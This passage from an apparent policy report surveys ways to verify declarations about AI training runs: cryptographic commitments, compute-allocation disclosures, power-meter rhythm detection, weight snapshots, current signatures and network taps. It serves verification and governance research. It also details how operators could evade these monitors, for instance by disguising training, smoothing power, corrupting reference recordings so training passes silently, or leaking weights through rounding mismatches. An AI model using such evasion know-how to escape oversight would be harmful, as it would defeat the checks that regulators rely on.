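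The commitment deals with a conflict over secrecy. Training code and data choices are among a developer's most valuable secrets, and a company or country may refuse to give them to a verifier that also deals with its rivals. A commitment lets the operator fix the contents now and reveal them later, if at all:

1. The operator combines its files with a long random number and runs a hash function on the result. This produces a short string, the fingerprint.
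2. It sends only the fingerprint to the verifier. The random number prevents the verifier from guessing likely contents and testing whether they match.
3. If a question arises later, the operator shows the files and the random number to an inspector, perhaps in a secure room.
4. The inspector repeats the calculation. If anyone has altered a single character, the fingerprints will differ.

This proves that the operator has not rewritten the files since making the declaration, but not that the chips ever ran them. Showing that they did requires a check on the job itself, such as comparing the declared work with the electric current each chip draws, as in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026).

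MIRI's treaty would instead give the agency the code itself. The agency would have to keep the information secure and could share it with other countries only if it found a violation. Direct access makes the review more thorough, but a leak from the agency could spread the techniques the treaty is meant to contain. A commitment is less likely to leak the code and probably easier to negotiate, but it delays any review of the code until someone has a reason to demand one.

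### Declaring how a company divides its computation

A developer could instead report how it uses all of its computation, without declaring each large run separately. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose this as a first step towards slowing AI development. Companies would regularly disclose how they divide their chip-hours, and could then move some of those hours from improving AI capabilities to other uses, such as serving customers and safety research.

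The company first logs every job it runs. The entry for a research job records the job's owner, chip type, time period, code and datasets, and links to any other jobs it started. The entry for an inference job records the user, the model and the number of tokens. The company then converts the hours on different chips into a common unit and uses both AI and human reviewers to classify each job. Capabilities research includes training more capable models, experimenting on better algorithms, generating training data, and any work with both safety and capability benefits.

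In Dean and Larsen's example, a company uses 64% of its computation for capabilities research and 19% to serve customers, while 7% is idle. The company might publish such figures every two weeks, along with its method, an error estimate, and descriptions of perhaps 30 randomly chosen projects from outside capabilities research. An outside auditor would check the disclosure.

The scheme addresses a problem with declarations that cover only training runs. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argues that delaying runs without slowing research lets software improvements accumulate. The developer can use them all at once when the runs resume, and a rival may steal them in the meantime. Total research computation also includes the many smaller experiments that precede a large run and stay far below any threshold.

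The published figures, however, would give little warning of a particular run, because they are retrospective and combine everything into a few categories. A 10²⁶ FLOP run on the million-chip cluster could begin and end well before the next disclosure, and then appear only as part of the total for capabilities research. The underlying log is much more useful because it records each job, its code and when it ran. An auditor with continuous access to the log could notice the run within hours, if the company logged it truthfully.

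Dean and Larsen do not think the basic version would survive a determined effort to cheat. They estimate that additional auditing measures could keep the error at about 6% even under strong pressure. If that means 6% of all computation, a company with a million H100-equivalents could misreport the work of 60,000 of them. Those chips would pass 10²⁵ FLOP in about five days and 10²⁶ in 48 days. With an error of 6%, auditors could tell whether a company had cut its capabilities research from 64% to 20%, but they could not rule out a forbidden run. Dean and Larsen published the proposal quickly and say they are not very confident in any single detail, so the 6% is best read as a target for auditors.

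### What is an unchecked declaration worth?

A declaration is the best warning available from an operator that intends to comply. It takes little effort to produce, because the developer has already planned the run, and the verifier can receive it weeks before training starts. Declarations also help the verifier decide where to look. If nine of ten large sites have declared training runs and the operator of the tenth says the site is serving customers, inspectors can look more closely at unusual signs at the tenth.

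An operator that intends to cheat can say nothing, or describe the training run as inference. A declaration alone does not expose a false account of known chips or the use of hidden ones. It may even do harm if governments treat complete forms as evidence that nothing is wrong. European campaigners raised this concern in a November 2026 open letter, summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). They pointed out that the Act's most demanding duties rest on companies' own declarations, and asked the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about computation.

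A duty to declare training runs makes violations easier to prove, even without routine checks. If someone discovers an undeclared run, the omission is already a violation, so the verifier doesn't have to show that the run was too large or the model too dangerous, either of which may take weeks. Evidence collected for other purposes, such as an electricity bill or an employee's testimony, can also expose a false declaration. Dean and Larsen expect that executives who have to sign declarations would check their own companies more carefully to avoid accidentally signing a false one.

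How much this deters depends on the penalty. The EU can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. California's maximum under SB 53 is $1 million per violation. At an assumed $2 per chip-hour, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP costs nearly $140 million, so a single maximum fine in California would add less than 1% to the cost of a hidden run. A government hiding its own run from a treaty partner would not face a fine, but would have to consider the risk of discovery and how its partners might respond.

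## Can a power meter show that a large training run is under way?

A declaration comes from the operator, so checking it requires evidence that the operator doesn't control. Electricity use is a good candidate because every calculation on a chip uses energy, and a verifier can attach its own meter to the supply cable of a building, a rack or a single chip without reading any code or data. The overall level of power shows how busy the site is, and a regular rise and fall about once a second suggests that many chips are training a model together.

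### A busy site could be doing either

*Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (Vercellino, Willard and colleagues, 2026) recorded the power of Nvidia H100 servers ten times a second as they trained, fine-tuned and served models. The researchers used the recordings to simulate a year at two data centres, one running training and fine-tuning jobs and the other running inference to answer users' requests. With 80% of servers occupied on average, the training site averaged 59% of its rated power and peaked at 73%, while the inference site averaged 66% and peaked at 80%.

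The daily pattern doesn't reliably distinguish training from inference either. Demand at the inference site rose after 9 a.m. and fell after 10 p.m., but the training site also had a daily cycle, because its users submitted more jobs at certain hours. Both patterns faded as the sites filled up. A high, flat load therefore shows only that a site is nearly full.

A low load is more informative than a high one. An idle server in these measurements drew 420 watts, about 12% of its rated 3,520 watts. If an operator declares that a cluster is idle and the meter shows a load near the idle level, no large run can be under way there, provided the meter covers every source of power, including on-site generators. A meter would therefore be useful for checking that an operator has paused.

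### Where the rhythm comes from

Most of a busy chip's power goes into switching transistors, so the chip draws more power when more of its circuits switch in each clock cycle. Its power draw falls during synchronisation because many of its arithmetic units are waiting for data.

A meter on a whole building can detect these power swings because the chips swing in sync. Their swings add up, so 100,000 chips produce a swing 100,000 times that of one chip. If the chips worked independently, their peaks and troughs would mostly cancel, and the combined fluctuation would grow only with the square root of their number, to about 316 times that of one chip.

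Kimpson and colleagues simulate chips that each have a variable load of up to 850 watts, which falls by 30% during synchronisation. Across the example cluster of 100,000 chips, the load swings by about 25 megawatts every second. If each chip's load fluctuated by the same amount but independently, the total would vary by only about 80 kilowatts.

Measurements support this. Vercellino and colleagues found that power fluctuations grew in proportion to the number of servers in a job, although their largest jobs used only 16 servers with four chips each. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (Ardestani, Piga and colleagues, 2026) describes a Meta site with 83,000 Nvidia GB200 processors and 150 MW of power. It reports that when most of the processors work on one pretraining job, the power swings become large enough to threaten the stability of the grid and possibly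 damage electrical equipment.

Inference has cycles too, since a server generates text one token at a time. But the length of each step keeps changing as requests come and go. Processing a new prompt also briefly raises power use, at an unpredictable moment. And servers answering different groups of users don't need to wait for each other.

In the simulations by Kimpson and colleagues, power draw varied more during inference than during training within the range of frequencies they searched. But the variation during inference was spread across the whole range, while training concentrated it in a narrow peak.

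### Following a rhythm that drifts

A test for a fixed beat would be simple but fragile, because anything that slows the run also slows the beat. In the simulations, a standard test for a peak at one frequency detected 98% of runs with a steady beat, but only 59% when the beat wandered by about 0.1 hertz (Hz, cycles per second) and 23% when it wandered by 0.4 Hz.

Kimpson and colleagues therefore borrowed a method that engineers developed for sonar and physicists later used to search for gravitational waves. It looks for a frequency that stands out from its neighbours and changes only gradually. For a five-minute recording, it works as follows:

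1. Cut the recording into 36 overlapping frames of 16 seconds each.
2. In each frame, measure the strength of 23 frequencies between 0.3 and 1.7 Hz.
3. Compare each frequency with the median for that frame. The contrast, L, is the natural logarithm of the ratio.
4. Choose one frequency per frame to form a path, and find the path with the highest score.

The score is

**V = (1/N) × max [ Σ L(kⱼ) − Σ |kⱼ − kⱼ₋₁| ]**

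Here N is the number of frames and kⱼ is the frequency chosen in frame j, numbered in steps of 1/16 Hz. The first sum is larger for paths that stay on strong frequencies. The second subtracts one point for every step the path moves between frames.

If the training rhythm is 20 times as strong as the median in every frame, its contrast is about 3.0. If the rhythm also shifts by one step in half of the frames, the deduction averages 0.5 and the final score is about 2.5. Random noise also produces strong frequencies, but they change from frame to frame, so the deductions for following them cancel most of the contrast gained. One simulated inference recording scored 0.73, below the alarm threshold of about 0.91. The researchers chose that threshold so that 1% of honest recordings would exceed it.

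The tracker was tested on 200 simulated recordings with a large training run and 200 with inference in its place. In each recording, the main job, whether training or inference, took 90% of the variable power, and a mixture of small training and fine-tuning jobs took the rest. The tracker detected every large training run when the rhythm wandered by up to 0.4 Hz, 99% at 0.8 Hz and 96% at 1.5 Hz.

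A benchmark test that was given the exact average frequency pattern of both kinds of load caught all of them, so a better detector could add at most four percentage points here. The larger uncertainty is whether real data centres resemble the simulated ones.

If they do, the signal arrives very early in the run. In five minutes the 100,000-chip cluster performs about 1.2 × 10²² FLOP, or roughly 0.01% of a 10²⁶ FLOP run. The million-chip cluster would complete about 0.1% of the run in the same time.

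### What kind of meter is good enough?

The meter needs to take at least two readings a second. Many meters filter out fast changes before taking a reading, to avoid distortion. Kimpson and colleagues estimate that these meters would need to take about 3.4 readings a second.

Each reading must also cover no more than half a second. An average over one full cycle is the same wherever the cycle begins, so a one-second average nearly erases a one-second rhythm. In the simulations, averaging over a full second cut detection to 32%, even when the meter reported 20 times a second. Taking only one reading a second had almost the same effect.

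These requirements are modest, but the equipment already in a data centre may not meet them. At the Meta site that Ardestani and colleagues describe, the power supply in each rack measures power every tenth of a second and averages the results over one second. Meta's systems record that average only every few seconds. This is adequate for avoiding overloads, but most of the training rhythm would be missing from the logs. A verifier would have to install its own meter, which it would probably want to do anyway, since the operator could alter the logs.

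Transformers and other equipment between the chips and the meter can also weaken the signal. In simulation, losing half of the power swing at the training frequency barely affected the tracker, but losing at least 90% of it, at frequencies near 1 Hz, reduced detection to between 45% and 63%. The verifier should test each site with a known training job before relying on its meter.

### How often does it catch a disguised run?

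The results so far assume an operator who does not try to hide the training run. Kimpson and colleagues also tested eight kinds of disguise at 46 settings, and the tracker still caught at least 95% of five-minute recordings at 43 of them. In further tests they found a more effective disguise, which hid 73% of the recordings.

A frontier run lasts much longer than five minutes, however, and weak evidence can accumulate. The researchers combined successive recordings in a test designed to remain valid however long it runs, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per run. Against the most effective disguise, it gave these results:

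| Time since training began | Disguised runs flagged | Progress towards 10²⁶ FLOP on 100,000 chips |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 44% | 0.14% |
| 6 hours | 75% | 0.9% |
| 24 hours | 87% | 3.5% |

Watching for longer might not catch the remaining 13%. In 25 of the 200 simulated runs, the evidence did not grow on average, so the test might never have raised an alarm.

In a small experiment, the disguise increased the computation needed to train a model to the same quality by 93%. Adjusting the training settings in the operator's favour reduced the increase to 81%. At 93%, a model that normally takes 29 days to train on the example cluster would take 56. The operator would have to pay for the extra 27 days and risk discovery by other means during that time.

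This figure is uncertain because it comes from a model with only 30 million weights, thousands of times fewer than a frontier model has. Nobody has published a measurement of the cost at frontier scale. There may also be cheaper disguises that the researchers did not try. A near-doubling of cost and an 87% chance of detection on the first day would probably be a strong deterrent for a company, but a government that expected a decisive advantage from the model might accept both.

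### Measurements on real chips

Two other studies from 2026 avoid simulated data by measuring individual chips. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a sensor around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 and recorded the current ten million times a second. They made 930 five-second recordings, covering 17 language models and 25 tasks unrelated to AI. A classifier sorted the recordings into training, inference and other work. It was right 97% of the time on models that were not in its training data, whereas always guessing the most common answer would have been right 55% of the time.

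The clearest sign of training that the sensor picked up was a recognisable dip in current during the weight update, which occurs because the chip is mostly moving data to and from memory. This dip is separate from the one-second beat and appears even when a chip trains alone, so a verifier could use it where the rhythm of the whole building is faint.

Gargiulo and Kulp also recorded training disguised in four ways. They tested the classifier on each disguise after training it on the other three. It caught at least 99% of the disguised training for three of the disguises, but only 48–88% for the hardest one, depending on the model. A rule they wrote for that disguise raised this to at least 98%, but a new disguise might need a new rule. The disguises slowed training by 28–69% on the four models for which they report slowdowns.

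In this study's inference recordings, the models processed prompts but never generated replies, which is a large part of what a real service does. The classifier might do better or worse on a real service. Installing the sensors on 100,000 chips would also be a burden, though a random sample could be enough. If a forbidden run used 10% of the chips, 44 randomly placed sensors would have a 99% chance of covering at least one chip in the run, assuming the operator could not steer the run around the sensors.

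Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, used the chips' built-in sensors. Nvidia GPUs report their power, temperature, memory use and several other quantities about once a second. The researchers trained a classifier on data from about 1,400 runs on nine types of GPU. It distinguished training from other work with 98.2% accuracy, and wrongly flagged about 3% of the other work as training.

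The researchers then took turns improving the disguises and the classifier. In the final round, they used detailed knowledge of how the classifier worked to design the disguises, and the classifier caught 43–87% of the disguised jobs it had not trained on. It did much better when a job used several GPUs, catching at least 99.6% of disguised training on machines with up to eight. This is encouraging because a large training run needs many thousands of GPUs.

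The weakness of this approach is that an operator who controls the machine could report false numbers. Rahman and Tajdari say the chips would need a tamper-resistant way to read the sensors, a secure signature on the data, and protection for the monitoring software. An outside meter needs none of these, although someone still has to guard it.

| | Kimpson and colleagues | Gargiulo and Kulp | Rahman and Tajdari |
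|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor | Meter on the building's supply | Clamp on one chip's power cables | Sensors built into the chip |
| Evidence | Simulated data centres | One H200 | Nine types of GPU |
| Result without disguise | At least 96% detection at 1% false alarms | 97% accuracy | 98.2% accuracy on all runs, including disguised ones |
| Hardest disguise | 87% flagged within a day | 48–88%, or at least 98% with an added rule | 43–87% |
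| Must trust the operator's hardware | No | No | Yes, unless protected |

The percentages in the third row are not directly comparable. Accuracy is the share of all recordings that a classifier labels correctly, so it depends on the mix of work in the test. It also does not show the false-alarm rate. With a false-alarm rate of 3% per half-minute period, each chip would produce about 86 false alarms a day, so a verifier would have to combine evidence over time and across chips before acting.

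### Innocent work with a regular beat

A power meter detects a rhythmic load whether or not it comes from training. Kimpson and colleagues simulated five loads that were not training a model, including inference requests arriving in regular bursts, a repetitive program unrelated to AI, and a power controller that switched up and down. They tested three classifiers that used more information than the tracker's score, and each classifier labelled at least 97% of the recordings of every load as training.

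The 1% false-alarm rate therefore applies only to a site whose honest work resembles the simulated inference. At a site that processes large batches of documents on a regular cycle, almost every recording might set off an alarm. The verifier could reduce this problem by studying each site while it is known to be free of training and listing the frequencies its equipment normally produces, but ignoring those frequencies would leave gaps in the monitoring.

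The permitted work may include training, since an agreement with a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP would allow many smaller runs and fine-tuning jobs, each with its own rhythm of power use. The simulated tracker still found the main run when its share of the variable power fell to 20%, but the rest of that power went to smaller training jobs, which may have caused some of the alarms. At a site that trains many models at once, an alarm is therefore very weak evidence of a large run.

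### Smoothing for the sake of the grid

Data centre operators have a good reason to remove the power swings that a verifier would look for. Power grids must constantly balance supply and demand, and large loads that rise and fall together can set off oscillations across a wide area. *Forced Oscillations in Power Systems Induced by Data Centers Hosting AI Workloads* (2026) notes that the body responsible for North American grid reliability has expressed concern about this. *Source Side Mitigation of AI Datacenter Power Fluctuations* (2026) describes grid connection requirements that would limit how much a site's power may oscillate.

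Operators can smooth the load with batteries or software. The rack-level power supply in *EasyRider* spreads millisecond changes in power over 30 seconds or more, which would remove most of a one-second rhythm. Smoothing the load of an entire large site is harder, and *Communication Delay Robust Control of BESS for AI Training Load Smoothing* (2026) describes controlling large batteries for this purpose as an open problem.

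Meta has already used software to keep processors drawing power when they would otherwise be waiting. Ardestani and colleagues report that this "completely mitigated" the pulses from training across a large cluster and slowed the training by less than 3%.

That result weakens the argument that hiding a run must carry a large penalty. The 93% penalty applies to an operator who must change how the run trains in order to disguise it. A site that smooths its power only to protect the grid may become hard to monitor with very little penalty. Kimpson and colleagues did not model an energy store large enough to flatten the load, and nobody has published a test of their tracker on Meta's smoothed power. The smoothed power might still contain a faint rhythm that is invisible on a graph but detectable over several hours.

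If a battery does the smoothing, the verifier can put its meter between the battery and the chips, or on the battery itself. The battery has to charge and discharge in time with the training, so a meter on it also picks up the rhythm. Software smoothing is harder to get around because it happens inside the chips, and no cable carries the original signal. The parties could require operators to declare such software and switch it off for short tests, but a grid operator might reasonably object. More probably, a verifier at such a site would have to rely on other evidence.

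### Can energy show how much computation took place?

Many of the rules in question set a limit on computation, so it would be convenient if the verifier could read the total from an electricity bill. In principle the calculation is simple:

**energy used = number of operations × energy per operation + overhead**

The same amount of electricity can power very different amounts of computation, because the energy per operation varies widely. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) measured from 0.8 to 19.5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per operation on an Nvidia A100, a 25-fold range. The main cause was the precision of the numbers, since arithmetic with more digits uses more energy. The values being multiplied also mattered. Even when all the numbers were 16-bit, the most energy-intensive operations used twice as much energy as the least intensive.

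The researchers then asked how much undeclared work a chip could do while its total energy use still looked honest. They assumed that the verifier had confirmed the declared work and its number format, and expressed the answer as a share of the chip's full capacity in that format. Their theoretical upper limit was 1.16, which exceeds 1 because the chip can do more operations per second in some formats than in others. In a demonstration, the hidden work reached 0.41.

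For the example cluster, 0.41 of full capacity is about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per second, the speed of the entire example training run. An energy reading alone could therefore fail to rule out a second run as large as the declared one. This comparison is rough because the measurements come from a single older chip and are based on less demanding operations than those in most training.

The upper limit is also somewhat pessimistic. The operations that used the least energy in the experiment multiplied zeros, which would not train anything. When Kimpson and colleagues measured realistic language-model calculations, the energy per hidden operation was about five times higher.

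More information narrows the range considerably:

| What the verifier knows or assumes | Most hidden work, as a share of capacity |
|---|---|
| The declared work took place in the stated number format | 1.16 |
| It can also repeat the declared work and measure its energy use | 0.34 |
| The hidden work resembles the measured language-model calculations | 0.071 |
| The chip was active throughout, so its overhead is better known | 0.059 |

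Each row includes the conditions above it. Even the second row is hard to satisfy, because the verifier must know the clock speed at which the operator's chips ran. Without that knowledge, the limit stays near 1, and Kimpson and colleagues say that no suitable way to check the clock speed is ready for use.

Even the 5.9% of capacity in the last row is a lot of compute on a large site. On the example cluster, it would supply 10²⁵ FLOP in about 20 days and 10²⁶ in roughly 200. A limit of this size would help enforce a high compute threshold over a few months, but not a low one.

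Time is a better guide than energy to how much computation a run could have done. Suppose the meter shows that training on the 100,000-chip cluster began on 1 March and has continued without a break. At the top speed assumed for the example, the chips would need at least 11.6 days to reach 10²⁶ FLOP, so the verifier knows it has until at least 12 March. The calculation requires an accurate count of the chips and a reliable figure for their top speed in the number format that the run uses.

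### What does an alarm establish?

An alarm is most useful where the operator has declared that no training is taking place. If a site declared to be serving customers shows a regular pattern in its power draw for several hours, either the declaration is false or incomplete, or the site is running one of the innocent loads that look similar. An inspector can then ask which job caused the pattern during those hours, and an honest operator should have a log that identifies it.

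At a site with permission to train, the verifier should expect the same reading. The meter can still record when training starts and stops, so the verifier can check the dates in a declaration. A sudden change in the rhythm may also mean that one job has replaced another, because the time for each training step depends on the model's size, the batch size and the arrangement of the chips. But a developer can change the batch size during an ordinary run, so a change in rhythm would justify a question but wouldn't prove that a new model is being trained.

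The rhythm does not identify the model or show what it can do. Two runs with the same design and hardware could have the same power trace even if one trains a model on medical papers and the other on computer exploits. The meter also cannot show whether a run is permitted, since that depends on its size, its purpose and what the operator declared. To settle those questions, the verifier has to examine the job itself, for instance by comparing the current its chips draw with the current drawn when the declared work is repeated.

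## How can a verifier check a running job against its declaration?

When an operator has permission to train, the verifier must check whether the run on the chips is the declared one. The operator holds almost all the evidence (the code, the data and the weights) and wants to keep it secret. The methods proposed so far therefore record something small that the operator cannot change afterwards, then require the operator to account for it.

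### Snapshots of the weights

Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed the scheme that started this line of work. It relies on the fact that a model's weights at any moment follow almost entirely from the starting weights, the settings and the data processed so far. An operator who trained on different data, or for longer, would have different weights in the chips' memory. The scheme has six steps:

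1. At random moments, the chip's built-in software (its firmware) briefly freezes the chip and copies the part of the model's weights in its memory. The copy goes to the operator's own storage, and the chip keeps a fingerprint of it.
2. The developer keeps a transcript of the run, containing the settings, the training data in order and a series of checkpoints.
3. An inspector picks chips at random from a register of everything the operator owns, checks their serial numbers, looks for tampering and reads the fingerprints.
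4. For each fingerprint, the operator supplies the transcript of the run that produced it.
5. The verifier tests the transcript by repeating short segments of training. It starts from one checkpoint, processes the listed data and compares the result with the next checkpoint, allowing for small differences caused by hardware.
6. If the transcript passes, the verifier checks it against the rules, such as a limit on total computation or a ban on certain data.

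The snapshots have to be taken at random times because an operator who knew the schedule could load harmless weights just before each one. Steps 5 and 6 take place on a cluster that both sides trust and that has no outside connection, so the verifier learns the result without seeing the data.

### How many chips must an inspector visit?

A large run uses many chips, and one incriminating snapshot is enough to expose it. If the verifier inspects at the end of each period and wants to catch runs that fit within one, Shavit's formula reduces to

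**chips to inspect = log(1 − p) / log(1 − u × v)**

Here p is the desired chance of catching the run, u is the smallest share of the operator's chips that could have completed it in the period, and v is the chance that a chip saved at least one snapshot. Suppose an operator owns a million H100s, and the verifier wants a 90% chance of catching a run of 10²⁶ FLOP with monthly inspections:

- At top speed, one chip performs 2.6 × 10²¹ FLOP in 30 days. The run therefore needs at least 38,600 chips, or 3.9% of the total.
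- If each chip saves a snapshot every ten days on average, it has a 95% chance of saving at least one in 30 days.
- A randomly chosen chip has a 3.7% chance of holding evidence (3.9% × 95%).
- The chance that every inspection misses falls below 10% at 62 chips.

Sixty-two chips a month out of a million is a small burden. Smaller runs are much harder to catch, as the yearly totals that Shavit calculates on the same assumptions show:

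| Size of run | Inspections a year, 100,000 chips | Inspections a year, 10 million chips |
|---|---|---|
| 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP (GPT-3, 2020) | 24,300 | 2.4 million |
| 2.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP (Google's PaLM, 2022) | 2,980 | 299,000 |
| 9.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 771 | 77,200 |
| 1.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 60 | 6,020 |

An operator gains little by spreading the run over more months on fewer chips, since inspectors then get more chances to find each chip. Shavit estimates that catching runs of 10²⁵ FLOP would take about 232 inspectors in a world with ten million chips, each three times as fast as an H100. The IAEA had 280 inspectors in 2021.

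The formula guarantees detection only for runs that reach twice the threshold. A snapshot from early in a run can't prove a violation, because the developer might have stopped before the limit. To be sure of catching a run at 10²⁶ FLOP, the verifier would have to set the threshold in the formula to half that, which raises the number of inspections from 62 to about 125.

Monthly inspections are also too slow to stop a 29-day run, let alone one of 2.9 days. But Shavit describes a version where the chip sends each fingerprint to a trusted server immediately. On the 100,000-chip cluster, the server would receive about 10,000 fingerprints a day, or one every nine seconds. In principle, a verifier could use these to detect training before any transcript arrived, because training changes the weights at every step, while a model serving customers has fixed weights and so keeps producing the same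 fingerprints. Inspectors would then visit mainly to check for tampering. The firmware would need to locate the weights in memory, and their location depends on how the developer wrote the training code.

### Can the operator forge the transcript?

Checking the transcript is the least secure part of the scheme. An operator might construct a false transcript that leads to the right weights. Knowing the true transcript helps, and the operator may be willing to spend more on the forgery than on the original run. Researchers had already fooled earlier versions of the retraining test, and Shavit left a provably secure version as an open problem.

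One defence is to make the developer commit to its data and settings before training begins. The developer can't know in advance what the weights will be at a randomly chosen later point, so it can't prepare a false transcript that ends with those weights. This suits pretraining, where the data already exists. In reinforcement learning, the model generates much of its training material during the run, and Shavit saw no obvious way to extend the defence to it. This limitation matters more now that developers use more reinforcement learning.

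An operator could also report one long run as several short ones, each starting where the last ended. Shavit would prevent this by requiring every run to start from random weights produced by a known procedure. But post-training normally starts from an existing model, so an agreement would need a way to link each run's transcript to those of the earlier runs and add up the computation used in all of them. Small runs need transcripts too, because a verifier cannot tell from a fragment of the weights how large the run was.

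Shavit proposed a design and listed its unsolved problems, and later researchers have mostly worked on its parts separately. Many now look for evidence outside the chip. Cankaya gives two reasons for this in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*: new chip features take years to reach data centres, and rival governments have no accepted way to prove that a complex chip contains no hidden backdoor.

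### Comparing the current with a recording

A verifier can instead record what the declared work looks like from outside the chip, and flag anything different. Kimpson's *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* tests this approach, known as a signature check, on a single Nvidia H200. A sensor around the chip's power cable recorded 23.4 hours of current during 62 jobs. The declared work consisted of generating replies, reading prompts and idling. The check works as follows:

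1. Cut the recording into five-second windows and describe each with 25 measures of the current's pattern, ignoring its overall strength.
2. Fit a model to the declared work alone. The model divides the windows at random, again and again, and treats those that quickly end up on their own as unusual.
3. Use separate recordings of declared work to set the alarm threshold, so that 5% of those windows exceed it.
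4. Raise an alarm when three of five consecutive windows exceed the threshold.

The monitor looks for departures from the declared work, so the verifier doesn't need to guess how an operator might disguise training. In Kimpson's tests, it flagged at least 99.9% of the windows that contained training, including training disguised in five ways. Kimpson also hid 188 bursts of training, lasting from five seconds to four minutes, within periods of inference. The monitor detected all of them, with a median delay of 3.0 seconds.

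It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, but the chip was idle for 8.35 of those hours and generated replies for less than half an hour, which is too short to measure a false-alarm rate. Kimpson puts the upper bound at 6.3 false alarms per hour of generating replies. Even at one false alarm per chip every 8.8 hours, monitoring 44 chips (the sample size suggested earlier for power sensors) would produce about 120 false alarms a day.

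The results also come from one small model on one chip, and the disguises did not adapt to the monitor. A real service runs many models under changing loads, and the verifier would need recordings of all of them. Recordings from one day may not be enough. In a rough test, a monitor using recordings from a single session as its reference flagged 29% of the same kind of work on other days.

### Loud and silent failures

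The verifier has to make the reference recordings on the operator's own chips, so an operator can try to corrupt them. Inspectors might also forget to record the chip while it is idle. Idle periods would then look unlike anything in the reference and set off the alarm. In Kimpson's test, the alarm was on for 99.97% of idle time, so the verifier would soon realise that the reference was incomplete.

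If the operator secretly trains while the verifier is recording the work that sets the threshold, the training looks unusual and pushes the threshold up, so later training no longer exceeds it. In the experiment, adding 90 seconds of training to 28 minutes of honest work was enough to hide the best-disguised run completely. The monitor also raised fewer alarms on honest work, so a verifier would have had no reason to suspect a problem.

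An honest mistake can have the same effect. When Kimpson used idle periods to set the threshold but not to fit the model, the threshold also rose. The monitor missed all 188 bursts and raised no alarms on declared work.

Verifiers can test for silent failure by running a known training job and checking whether the monitor flags it. An ordinary job would expose the mistake with the idle recordings, since that monitor flagged only 0.17% of ordinary training. After the 90 seconds of corruption, however, the monitor still caught more than 99% of ordinary training and missed only the disguised run, so the test job has to be as well disguised as the work an operator might hide. Inspectors also need to watch the reference recordings closely enough to be sure that no training takes place.

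At a site with permission to train, the reference would have to include training. Kimpson found that once full fine-tuning made up 7% of the recordings used to fit the model, the monitor flagged none of a separate full fine-tuning run. This suggests the check, as tested, would accept a forbidden run that resembled the permitted one. The check is well suited to enforcing a ban on training at a site, but a verifier monitoring a permitted run needs evidence of what the chips calculated.

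### Recording everything that enters and leaves

Network taps can supply some of that evidence. A tap is a device that copies the data passing through a cable. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose placing taps on every link between a data centre and the outside world. Together with the checks that Cankaya describes, the system would work like this:

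1. The tap computes a fingerprint of all the data crossing the boundary and sends only the fingerprints to the verifier. The operator stores the data itself.
2. A passive splitter, which is essentially two fused strands of optical fibre, gives the operator a copy of everything the tap sends. The operator can then confirm that no secrets are leaving.
3. The verifier later chooses some fingerprints at random. The operator must produce the matching data in an isolated computing room, along with the details needed to repeat the work.
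4. Computers belonging to each side repeat the calculation separately and compare results. Only an agreed verdict leaves the room.

If the data is missing or does not match its fingerprint, the operator has failed the check. If the data matches but the repeated calculation gives a different result, the declaration may be false or the equipment may be faulty, and the two sides have to investigate.

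Repeating a computation exactly is hard because computers round numbers, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits. Cankaya argues that the operator can make results reproducible by logging the chip type, weights, software versions, how the work was split between chips, and the batch size at each step.

If the verifier can't repeat a computation exactly, it has to tolerate small mismatches, which an operator could use to smuggle out data. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that each token of output could carry about 0.1 bits of hidden information. At that rate, 200,000 GPUs serving customers at full capacity could leak 40 megabits a second, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in under three days.

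### How many records must the verifier check?

Suppose an operator keeps a million records of its work in a month and 1,000 of them, or 0.1%, are false. One random check has a 0.1% chance of finding a false record. If f is the share of false records, the chance that n checks find at least one is

**1 − (1 − f)ⁿ**

Cankaya gives these results:

| Records checked | Chance of catching 1% false records | Chance of catching 0.1% false records |
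|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 10% |
| 300 | 95% | 26% |
| 1,000 | 99.996% | 63% |
| 3,000 | Almost 100% | 95% |
| 10,000 | Almost 100% | 99.995% |

The total number of records barely matters, so 3,000 checks work about as well for a billion records as for a million. This makes sampling attractive for very large sites.

Fewer checks may be enough to find a large violation. The 100,000-chip cluster performs about 10²⁶ FLOP in a month. If every record represents the same amount of computation, an operator who misreports a 10²⁵ FLOP run has to falsify about 10% of that month's records. Thirty checks would have a 96% chance of finding a false one.

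The calculation assumes that a check always recognises a false record and that hidden work leaves a record. But chips could do undeclared work between declared jobs and send nothing out. The verifier would need to either compare the declared work with what the chips could have done in the time, or fill the chips' spare memory so that no hidden model fits. Baker and colleagues suggest that taps could help with the second approach by checking that most of a cluster's memory holds agreed data, such as random numbers.

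### Why is training harder to check?

Every reply from an inference service passes through a network tap outside the building, but a training run can continue inside for weeks while very little data crosses the boundary. The clearest sign of training at the tap might be the finished weights leaving, which is too late if the aim was to stop the model from being created.

To follow a run as it happens, the verifier has to tap the links inside the cluster that carry gradients and checkpoints. Baker and colleagues estimate traffic at around 100 gigabytes a second between servers and terabytes a second between individual chips, and they consider chip-level taps very difficult. Cankaya expects taps on the internal links to record only random samples. For inference, by contrast, the verifier can place taps around a group of a few hundred chips that serves a model on its own.

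Repeating the work is also more expensive for training than for inference. At one step a second, the 29-day example run has about 2.5 million steps. To repeat a step, the verifier needs the weights from just before it, so the developer's checkpoint schedule determines the cost:

| | One checkpoint a day | One checkpoint every 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Checkpoints to store | 29 | About 25,000 |
| Time for 1,000 trusted chips to repeat one segment | 100 days | 2.8 hours |

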